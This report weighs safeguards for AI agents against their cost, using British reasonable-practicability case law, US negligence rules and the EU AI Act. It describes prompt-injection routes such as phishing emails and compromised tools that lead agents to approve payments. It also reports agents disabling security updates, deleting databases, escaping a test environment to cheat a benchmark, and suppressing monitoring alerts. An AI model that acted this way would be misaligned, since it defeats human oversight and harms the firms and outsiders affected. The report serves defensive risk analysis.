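# Deciding when a safeguard for AI agents is worth its cost

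## AI agents, their safeguards and what safeguards cost

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A deployment is one agent in one setting, with its particular tools, data, permissions and users. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an agent less likely or less severe. Safeguards cost money and take time, and most make the agent a little less useful, so someone has to decide which ones each deployment needs.

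Suppose a wholesale firm deploys two AI agents. The first, a mail assistant, reads about 200 emails a day from outside the firm, answers them, and pays suppliers' invoices of up to £5,000 without asking anyone. The second, a summariser, searches the firm's own documents, opens those that look relevant and shows an employee a summary. It cannot send, change or pay for anything. A vendor offers to rebuild either agent as a dual-model quarantine for £20,000 a year. In this design, one model plans and acts without ever reading untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but cannot act.

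For the mail assistant this might well be money the firm has to spend. Anyone who knows the firm's address can put text in front of the agent, and four invoices diverted to a fraudster's account would cost as much as the safeguard does. For the summariser it looks like waste. Strangers don't write the documents, and an attacker who did fool the agent would gain only a bad summary, which a person then reads. (Internal documents are not always internal in origin, though. A supplier's PDF that someone saved to the shared drive is outside text, and a firm that skips the quarantine should know how much of that it has.)

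### What agents are now allowed to do

There is no agreed definition of "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter definition to the 30 products it catalogues, requiring that an agent be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The summariser would not qualify. The looser definition is more useful for choosing safeguards, because removing an agent's write access is itself a safeguard, and under the stricter definition a system restricted in this way would no longer count as an agent.

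The kind of tool matters more than the label. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads count installations, mostly by developers, so they are better evidence of what people are trying out than of what businesses use every day.

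Surveys of firms show a similar trend. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year before, and only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Some firms may be growing more cautious, however. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% one month earlier.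 Some of that drop may come from differences in who answered, because a month is a short time for a real change of that size.

Anthropic's own figures look much less worrying. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An AI model classified the calls, and it could not see safeguards outside the traffic it was reading. The figures differ because a firm counts toward the 70% if it has given up approval anywhere, whereas Anthropic counted individual calls. Nearly half of those came from software engineering, where one job can involve many small file edits. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the mail assistant sends routinely.

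### Two routes to harm

An attacker can steer an agent through prompt injection, which means putting text in an email, web page or file that the agent should treat as data but obeys as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. It also describes a scenario close to the wholesaler's, in which a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do these things.

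An agent can also overstep without an attacker, by misreading the task it was given, making a mistake, or finding a shortcut that nobody wanted. The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause reboots. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) links the problem to autonomy, because less human oversight leaves more room to misread what users intend. Stein cites real cases of agents deleting live databases and exposing patient records. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems to cheat on a benchmark.

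It is hard to say how often each route leads to trouble. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). About a quarter of the respondents in the survey that Zorz describes had seen an agent start an action that nobody had approved. Either route could explain these incidents, and a firm that cannot audit its agents will struggle to tell which one did. The distinction matters for spending because a quarantine that keeps hostile text away from the acting model does little about an agent that misunderstands its own user.

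Both routes depend on the agent's tools. As Stein points out, an agent can follow a malicious instruction only if it has a tool to follow it with. An agent that makes a mistake but can only reason may mislead its user but cannot do anything itself. Tools account for most of the difference between the mail assistant and the summariser.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a hazard is the potential of something, by its nature, to cause harm. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. Stating a mail assistant's risk therefore takes more than calling it "risky"; the statement has to specify the harm, as in "the chance, over a year,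 that an outsider's email makes it pay the wrong account". The product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), defines risk similarly, as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm, and counts economic loss as harm.

Identifying the hazard takes some judgement. In HSE's example of a store of flammable liquid, the hazard is strictly the liquid's flammability, but HSE treats the storage as the hazard because that leads to practical options: store none, store less, store something safer, or store it better. Similarly, a wholesaler can't fix the fact that language models sometimes obey text they should only read, so it is more useful to describe the hazard as an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also pay £5,000. That description immediately suggests several remedies, some of them nearly free.

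Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place. One more safeguard should be judged by how much it reduces this residual risk, because measuring from the original risk makes it look more valuable than it is. Suppose the wholesaler first cuts the assistant's payment limit from £5,000 to £500. The quarantine would then have to prevent 40 diverted payments, rather than four, to cover its £20,000 price. It may still be worth that price because the assistant can still send damaging emails, but its value would now come mostly from preventing those.

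### The main safeguards

- Limited permissions give an agent only the accounts, data and actions that its task needs.
- A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach.
- Human approval holds back chosen actions until a person agrees to them.
- Filters scan what enters or leaves the agent, looking for injected instructions or for data that should stay inside.
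- Dual-model quarantine separates the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text.
- Logging records what the agent read and did, and a shutdown control lets someone stop it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend some form of all of these, including a split between "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles that resembles the quarantine. Products on the market offer these safeguards less consistently. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails. Those counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, so some agents may have safeguards that no one has described.

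The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. On that advice, the wholesaler should not have let its agent pay invoices at all, and would not need to decide whether a quarantine is worth its cost. This is probably a good default for a firm that hasn't analysed its own deployment. But many firms already use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, and they still need a way to choose safeguards.

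### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Some of the cost is computing. A second model or a filter on every message means more model calls, and about 20% of the respondents whom Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed said that operating costs had already constrained their use of AI. Some of it is delay, as when a supplier waits until Monday because the person who approves payments has gone home. Engineering is often the cost that stops people. An executive at the security vendor Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful, and that the day for locking it down rarely comes. (Illumio sells containment products, so it has an interest in saying this, but it fits the finding that 62% of respondents had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.)

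Safeguards also take staff attention, which is easy to overlook when adding up costs. If the mail assistant pays 40 invoices a day and each check takes two minutes, approvals take about 333 hours over 250 working days, or £10,000 at £30 an hour. That assumes staff check the fortieth invoice as carefully as the first. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Staff also need to read the logs, which are long and repetitive, because unread logs do little until after an accident.

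A safeguard can also stop the agent from doing useful tasks. A sandbox that blocks the web, for example, also blocks the courier's tracking page. Safeguards can also delay or prevent a deployment, and its benefits are then lost. If a security review takes six months, staff spend those months paying invoices by hand. OPSS allows that a failure to deliver a benefit can itself count as harm. That is reasonable, but anyone comparing costs with risks should count the lost benefit only once, as either a cost or a risk.

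HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* measures the sacrifice a safeguard requires in money, time and trouble, then subtracts whatever the duty-holder gains from it. The duty-holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for reducing a risk. If a log installed for safety also helps staff trace mislaid invoices, the firm should deduct the hours saved.

The wholesaler pays for all this, but it would not suffer all the harm. If the assistant emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer loses money and the firm may never find out why. The problem is greater with browser agents. Staufer and colleagues note that these act on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer. They also found that platforms for building agents tend to leave safeguards to the businesses that use the platforms, although those businesses cannot inspect the underlying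 model. A firm that compares the price of a safeguard only with its own expected losses will therefore buy too little protection for the mail assistant. It will come closer to the right amount for the summariser, because a bad summary mostly misleads the firm's own staff. British safety law addresses this problem by extending the duty to people the firm does not employ.

### Three questions

Three bodies of practice bear on the decision, and each is used to settle a different question. Under British health and safety law, a duty-holder must reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This standard is used to decide when to stop adding safeguards, by weighing a risk against "the trouble, time and money needed to control it", as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts it. Health and safety law does not cover a diverted invoice, so for many agents ALARP can be used as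 a method but is not legally required.

Risk tiers are classes of systems or uses to which a rule attaches a fixed set of duties. These duties apply regardless of how the owner of a deployment weighs cost against risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The owner can use it to show this to someone who has reason to doubt it. Tier rules can require more or less than a weighing of cost against risk would. For example, a rule might require logs from the summariser that the weighing would not justify, while the mail assistant might satisfy every rule for its tier and still lack a safeguard that its owner could easily add.

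## When the law calls a precaution reasonably practicable

British safety statutes require many safeguards only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase Parliament left undefined. Judges worked out its meaning, mostly in claims by injured workers and bereaved families. They use "precaution" for measures such as pit props and ear defenders, as this report uses "safeguard" for sandboxes and filters. Roughly, a duty-holder must take a precaution unless it can prove that the cost is out of proportion to the risk. Lawyers still argue about how far out of proportion the cost must be, and the rule applies to fewer AI agents than one might expect.

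### The mining cases

The weighing goes back to *Coltness Iron Company v Sharp* (1938). An engineer in a coal mine had to take the guard off a machine to see whether his repair had worked. While the machine was running, a passing workman slipped and caught his hand in the gears. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, excused the company. The gears lay open for only a few minutes, where hardly anyone but the engineer was likely to touch them, and Lord Atkin thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection "so disproportionate" that the defence succeeded. In *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* (2020), Mr Justice Martin Spencer in the High Court relied heavily on the word "so".

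Regulators still quote the test as *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) stated it. A hidden defect made the side of an underground roadway collapse, killing a colliery timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before the accident. The owner has a defence if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Later judges have counted the severity of the harm, as well as its likelihood, as part of the risk.

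The Coal Board lost because it had never made the comparison. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary by the legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr, more than half the existing roads already had artificial support, but the Board's officials had never considered whether this one should have it too. In passages that the High Court quoted in *Walsh*, Lord Justice Tucker referred to an inspector's opinion that the only way to ensure security was to support every road, and complained that the Board had left the court "in ignorance" of whether that was practicable. Lord Justice Singleton also found no evidence that it wasn't. These passages do not support the common retelling, in which the court decided that the Board need only shore up the roadways that needed it.

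Under this reasoning, a wholesaler that had quarantined some of its agents but never considered quarantining the mail assistant would be in a weak legal position, even if that quarantine later turned out to be poor value. The retelling is still good advice about pricing, because the vendor's £20,000 covers only one agent. If the firm multiplied that by every agent it runs, the total might look grossly disproportionate when the price for the mail assistant alone did not.

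Five years after *Edwards*, a mine owner won. The company in ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954) tapped its roofs to test them and did not prop them. A roof fell and killed a miner. The cause was slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect until the rock came down. Propping every roof was possible, but the House of Lords held that it was not reasonably practicable. Lord Mance lists Lord Reid's reasons in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011):

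- The danger was a very rare one.
- Props would have taken considerable trouble and expense, though not a prohibitive amount.
- They would not have given anything like complete protection.
- They would have given the miners a false sense of security.

Lord Reid agreed with Asquith, and added that because lives may be at stake, a court should not lightly find a practicable precaution unreasonable. In the same case, Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the question by itself.

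Two of Lord Reid's reasons apply easily to agents. Because protection may be incomplete, the firm should credit a safeguard only with the harm it would actually prevent, so a filter that misses half of the hostile emails gets half the credit. The firm should also count false security against the filter if the accounts clerk stops reading invoices because of it. Rarity applies less well. Slickenside is no more likely to occur where a roof is unpropped, whereas a fraudster who finds that one invoice trick works will send it again. A mail assistant that has run for six months without trouble may just not have been attacked yet.

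### Who has to prove what

In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1968), a worker at a paper mill was unloading bales of pulp from a railway wagon when a bale tipped under him and he fell. The Factories Act 1961 required his employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The House of Lords decided, by three votes to two, that the employer had to prove there was no practicable safeguard, rather than the worker having to prove there was one. Lord Guest reasoned that if the burden were on the worker, the statute would require no more than the ordinary duty of care that employers already owed, which he did not think Parliament had intended.

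The burden of proof decided *Edwards*, but it may rarely matter. Lord Dyson, in the UK Supreme Court majority in *Baker*, accepted that few cases are likely to depend on it. O'Leary, one of the barristers on the losing side, goes further in *Factory fit* and thinks it will hardly ever matter in practice. Claims about AI agents could easily depend on it, though, because the firm that runs the agent has the logs, the permissions and the vendor quotes, while a supplier whose money went astray has only an email thread. If the supplier had to prove that an approval step would have been cheap and would have caught the payment, the supplier would usually lose, even if both were true.

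The High Court described a limit to this burden in *Walsh*. The claimant had fallen from the back of a delivery van, and his lawyer suggested for the first time in cross-examination that the employer should have painted warning lines on the floor or issued hard hats. The judge thought this unfair. Unless a precaution is clear and obvious, the claimant has to raise it, with some evidence, before the employer has to explain the omission. A duty-holder therefore doesn't need to prepare a rebuttal for every conceivable safeguard, but it does need an answer for those that everyone in the field knows about. Human approval is clearly one of those for an agent that reads strangers' email and makes payments.

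The duty also covers only risks that are worth a reasonable person's attention. In *R v Chargot* (2008), an employer was prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 after a farm worker died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over. The defence argued that the prosecution had to specify and prove what the employer had done wrong. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had only to prove that people had not been kept safe from risk, because that is the result the Act requires. The employer then had to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Lord Hope limited this by reading "risk" to mean a material risk, one "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Trivial and fanciful risks don't count, and the law is not meant to make workplaces entirely free of risk.

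A diverted payment is plainly a material risk in this sense for the wholesaler's mail assistant, since five governments' cyber agencies have published warnings about something very similar. The summariser is harder to classify, because a hostile supplier PDF on the shared drive isn't fanciful, but its consequences may well be trivial.

### The dispute over "gross"

HSE still follows Asquith. Its guidance for its own staff, which it last updated in 2023, quotes *Edwards* and tells them that the exercise is not one of balancing costs against benefits. The duty-holder has to adopt the measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, so a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. The acceptable excess grows with the size of the risk. (HSE has suggested some rough multiples, but they are its own and not the courts'.)

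The difficulty comes from *Baker*, in which Mrs Baker's hearing was slightly damaged by 18 years of work in a knitting factory at a noise level of about 85 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 set the limit at 90. The trial judge found that employers could not have used cost or difficulty as a reason not to offer ear protection below that limit, but rejected her claim because her employer had met the accepted standard of the time. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and Lady Justice Smith held that once a workplace is unsafe, there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk before the employer can decline a precaution. The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three to two. Lord Mance called her requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute requires the employer to show that it did what was reasonably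 practicable and does not mention disproportion.

Employers' lawyers have quoted that line ever since. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) wrongly presents it as what "the Court said". The judges took the following positions.

| Judge | Found for | On how far cost must exceed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Mance | Employers | Rejected "substantial disproportion" (paragraph 84) |
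| Lord Dyson | Employers | Adopted paragraphs 82 and 83 of Lord Mance's judgment, and did not mention 84 |
| Lord Saville | Employers | Agreed in general terms with both, and did not discuss the point |
| Lord Kerr | Mrs Baker | Employer must establish gross disproportion |
| Lord Clarke | Mrs Baker | Relied on Lord Kerr's passage |

The paragraphs that Lord Dyson adopted address a different question, whether an employer may consider current standards and official guidance when judging what is reasonable. Lord Saville's general agreement arguably covers paragraph 84, and O'Leary seems to read the majority that way, since he reports them as requiring a disproportion that "need not be gross". But the remark is not binding, because the majority had already decided that the factory was "safe" by the standards of its day, so the employer needed no defence. Lord Mance himself wrote that the correctness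 of the Court of Appeal's reasoning on practicability did "not strictly arise". Such a comment is *obiter*, which means that later courts may find it persuasive but are free to disagree.

In *Walsh* the High Court did disagree. The claimant, a driver's mate, was waiting in the back of a van with its tail lift down when he fell about a metre to the ground and suffered a serious head injury. His employer could have told staff to keep the lift raised whenever someone was inside, and gave exactly that instruction after the accident. The trial judge, relying on Lord Mance, had simply balanced the precaution against the risk and found it disproportionate. Mr Justice Martin Spencer held that this was the wrong test. A precaution stops being reasonably practicable only when its cost and difficulty "so substantially outweigh" the risk, and a mere balance would give the employer an easy way out of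 a duty that Parliament meant to be onerous. He also found it surprising that anyone could call the measure impracticable when the employer had since adopted it. (The claimant recovered only half his damages, because he had lowered the lift himself and knew that the drop was there.)

*Walsh* is probably right about the history. Lord Mance described the disproportion rule as resting on remarks in two cases before *Marshall*, which suggests that *Marshall* had departed from them. But in *Marshall*, Lord Reid expressly agreed with Asquith. Lord Mance's view fits the wording of the statute better, because it uses "reasonably" without "grossly". The Supreme Court could adopt his view in future, but until it does, a duty-holder who plans on a simple balance is relying on one judge's aside against the position of HSE and a later High Court decision.

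The difference between a simple balance and gross disproportion matters when a safeguard costs more than it saves, but not grossly more, and a lot of agent safeguards probably fall in that range. Suppose the test applied to the wholesaler's money, and the £20,000 quarantine would save the mail assistant's owner three diverted invoices a year, or £15,000. On a simple balance, the firm could refuse the quarantine. Under gross disproportion it almost certainly couldn't, because the cost exceeds the benefit by only a third. For the summariser, where the benefit might be £200 a year, the cost is a hundred times the benefit, so the firm could refuse under either test.

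Parliament may yet settle the matter for the nuclear industry. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed dropping gross disproportion from the test and asking instead what is proportionate. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for this, and he expects the proposal to matter well beyond nuclear power. In the UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers rather than abolish it, and to keep the public and workers as well protected as before. They planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of 2026. Work on the wider package has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment that found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by late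 September. The changes would not alter the test for other industries.

The European Commission thought the test was too lenient, although British employers complained that it was too strict. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the Commission argued that European law made employers responsible for every harm to workers' health except in a few exceptional circumstances, and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let British employers escape that responsibility. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It found that the directive did not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive. Britain could therefore keep the phrase, and the ruling did not turn it into a plain cost-benefit test.

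### What counts as knowing about a risk

*Baker* also matters to owners of AI agents because the majority held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and then applied different dates to different employers. An average firm could rely on the 1972 code until the end of 1989. Two larger firms, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that noise below the official limit was harming some people, and the court held that their duty to act began at the start of 1985. The trial judge had allowed them the two years in between to put protection in place.

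An AI developer that has tested its own agent against hostile emails is in the same position as those larger firms. It can't rely on general guidance once its own results are worse than the guidance assumes. The wholesaler may be able to rely on the guidance for longer. O'Leary objects that this punishes employers who bother to find out, and that employers might be "well advised to keep their heads buried in the sand". The worry is fair, including for AI companies deciding whether to run a test whose results they may not like. But ignorance is a limited defence, because the standard statement of an employer's duty, which all five judges accepted, covers what the employer "knows or ought to know" and requires it to keep reasonably up to date. Two years to respond would also be very generous for software. Knitting factories in the 1980s had to buy ear defenders and persuade people to wear them,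 whereas a firm can lower an agent's payment limit in an afternoon.

The dissenting judges would have been stricter. Lord Kerr thought the code did not justify doing nothing, because it warned of harm below its own limit. He thought employers should have asked how many of their workers would be hurt. Experts had told the court that they advised clients on how to comply with the code, and Lord Kerr objected that nobody had asked them the obvious question of how to avoid foreseeable harm.

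### Whether the test binds AI agents

The legal test of reasonable practicability doesn't apply to most of what agents do today. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act protects the "health, safety and welfare" of employees, and section 3 protects other people from risks to their "health or safety" that arise from the employer's business. The Act doesn't cover the loss of money or confidential data, so it doesn't cover the mail assistant's diverted invoice.

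An agent that looks harmless can still come within the Act. Suppose the wholesaler sells cleaning chemicals, and an employee asks the summariser how to store one. If the summary leaves out the ventilation warning, the employee's health is at risk and section 2 applies. If the mail assistant tells a customer's cleaner that two products are safe to mix, section 3 applies. The firm would then have to show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, for instance by having the agent send the full safety sheet instead of paraphrasing it. The summariser hardly needs a safeguard against financial harm, but it may come within the Act before the mail assistant does.

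The 1974 Act can cover language models even though Parliament was not thinking about them when it passed the Act. The employers in *Baker* argued that the Factories Act 1961 did not cover noise because nobody had it in mind at the time. All five judges in the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument, because a general safety duty is "always speaking" and covers hazards that people recognise later. HSE takes the same view in its statement on AI. It expects a risk assessment wherever a use of AI affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyber attacks. It is less clear who else owes a duty. Section 6 of the 1974 Act requires the makers of machinery for use at work to design it to be safe, but rules about machinery are hard to apply to a language model that a business uses over the internet.

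Other law covers some of the gap. If the assistant emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, data protection law requires the firm's security to have been appropriate to the risk, and allows the firm to take cost into account. The firm's contracts may require reasonable care. Under English negligence law, courts also weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against the expense and inconvenience of a precaution, but someone with no relationship to the firm generally has no claim for purely financial loss, and the claimant has to prove the case. None of these rules contains a presumption in favour of the safeguard as strong as the one in ALARP.

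Safety researchers have proposed using ALARP for language models, starting with a hazard analysis of code-writing models that Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022. There is a good argument for this, because the test already deals with rare harms, uncertain benefits and safeguards that only partly work, and it gives people who disagree about an agent a common way to argue. The objection is that an owner who adopts ALARP voluntarily weighs risk against cost without bearing the burden of proof. An employer with no evidence loses in court, as the Coal Board did, but a product team with no evidence usually gets to launch. A firm that wants the burden of proof as well would have to give someone the authority to block a launch when the team hasn't made its case, and that person shouldn't be on the team.

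### American negligence and the California suit

American courts start from a balance without a thumb on the scale. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man whose job was to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand asked whether its owner should have kept someone on board, and put the answer as a piece of algebra. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause, then an owner who goes without the precaution is negligent when

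*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand reasoned, without using numbers, that in wartime, with tugs constantly moving barges about in a crowded harbour, an accident was likely enough that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. He left open whether the owner needed anyone there at night. Deciding when a person should watch an AI agent is a similar problem, and the agent's owner should likewise pay for someone to watch during the hours when something is most likely to go wrong.

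On the wholesaler's figures, *P* × *L* for the mail assistant is £15,000 and *B* is £20,000. Hand's formula would not require the quarantine, but the British gross disproportion test would. If the quarantine prevented five diverted payments a year, worth £25,000, both tests would require it. Hand's formula also has no margin for underestimating the risk. An owner who underestimates *P* by half can wrongly reject a safeguard that was worth buying, while the British test would often still require it.

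The test in product liability is slightly different. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many states follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. A dual-model quarantine is a natural candidate for the alternative design, but a claimant would have to show that it was feasible and that the agent could still do its job. California's rule is easier for claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is close to the rule in *Nimmo*. American courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI software, because they have not agreed on when software is a product.

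California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the largest American case about agent safeguards so far. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a complaint based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, rather than negligence or product liability. According to the complaint, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

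The central allegation about safeguards is that OpenAI knowingly built and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta says that OpenAI ignored warning signs and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

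OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He listed what the company had done since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI had earlier described some of the safeguards: more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring.

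Neither half of that reply would help much in a British court. On the first half, Mr Justice Mustill said in a 1984 case about deafness in shipyards that an employer is not "exonerated simply by proving that other employers are just as negligent". Common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable. On the second, the delivery firm in *Walsh* adopted a precaution after the accident, which made it very hard to say that the precaution had been impracticable before. California deliberately takes the opposite approach. Its evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that nobody has a reason to put off a repair.

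The public argument so far has left out the downsides of better isolation. Pusateri does not say in the statement that it would have been too expensive or would have spoiled the tests, and Bonta's allegations, as the press reports them, do not include an estimate of its cost. The court may still have to consider something similar, because a public nuisance in California has to be an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and judges decide that partly by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. If the court makes that comparison, it looks bad for OpenAI, because cutting a test environment off from the internet takes some engineering time and makes the tests somewhat less realistic, while the harm was a break-in at another company.

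The unfair-competition claim could succeed even if OpenAI wins that argument, because it concerns what OpenAI told people about its safety practices, not whether any particular safeguard was worth its cost. Bonta alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. Similarly, if the wholesaler's website promises customers that a person checks every payment, and nobody does, the wholesaler may be liable for that promise even if the check itself would have been grossly disproportionate.

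## What risk-tiered AI rules require

Tier rules don't require anyone to show that a safeguard is worth its cost, although the wording of several rules allows cost to be considered. Most existing tiers depend either on what an AI system is for or on how capable its underlying model is. Neither factor has much to do with why the wholesaler's mail assistant is more dangerous than its summariser.

### Placing an agent in the EU's tiers

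The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules, and it has no tier for agents. In its published answers to firms' questions, the European Commission treats an agent as an AI system that usually contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and for models both apply. The Act sorts systems into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. An estimate made when the Act was proposed put 85% of systems in the last tier, which carries almost no duties.

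A British firm first has to check whether the Act applies to it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers firms outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output. The Act doesn't cover the wholesaler's summariser, because only British staff read the summaries, but it probably covers the mail assistant once it answers a customer in Rotterdam.

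A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying suppliers isn't on that list, so the mail assistant's provider has only transparency duties, which began to apply in August 2026. The provider must make sure that people who write to the assistant know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark the assistant's text as artificially generated.

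Suppose the wholesaler opens a Dutch branch that uses the summariser to condense job applications and rank the applicants. The summariser becomes high-risk because recruitment is on the list, even though its permissions haven't changed. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

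The agent that can only read is subject to the long list of duties, while the agent that pays strangers only has to disclose that it is an AI. This makes some sense because the high-risk tier exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An applicant left off the shortlist because of a bad summary has suffered the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent, but a firm that pays a fraudster usually hasn't.

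### Does cost count in the high-risk duties?

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026). A provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them (including under foreseeable misuse), and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against thresholds it has set beforehand. It must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

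Read literally, the design duty applies regardless of cost. "Technically feasible" is close to "physically possible", which Lord Justice Asquith contrasted with "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards*. A CV is outside text, and applicants can hide instructions in it. If a £20,000 quarantine would stop those instructions from working, the literal reading requires the summariser's provider to build it, even if the benefit is worth only £200 a year.

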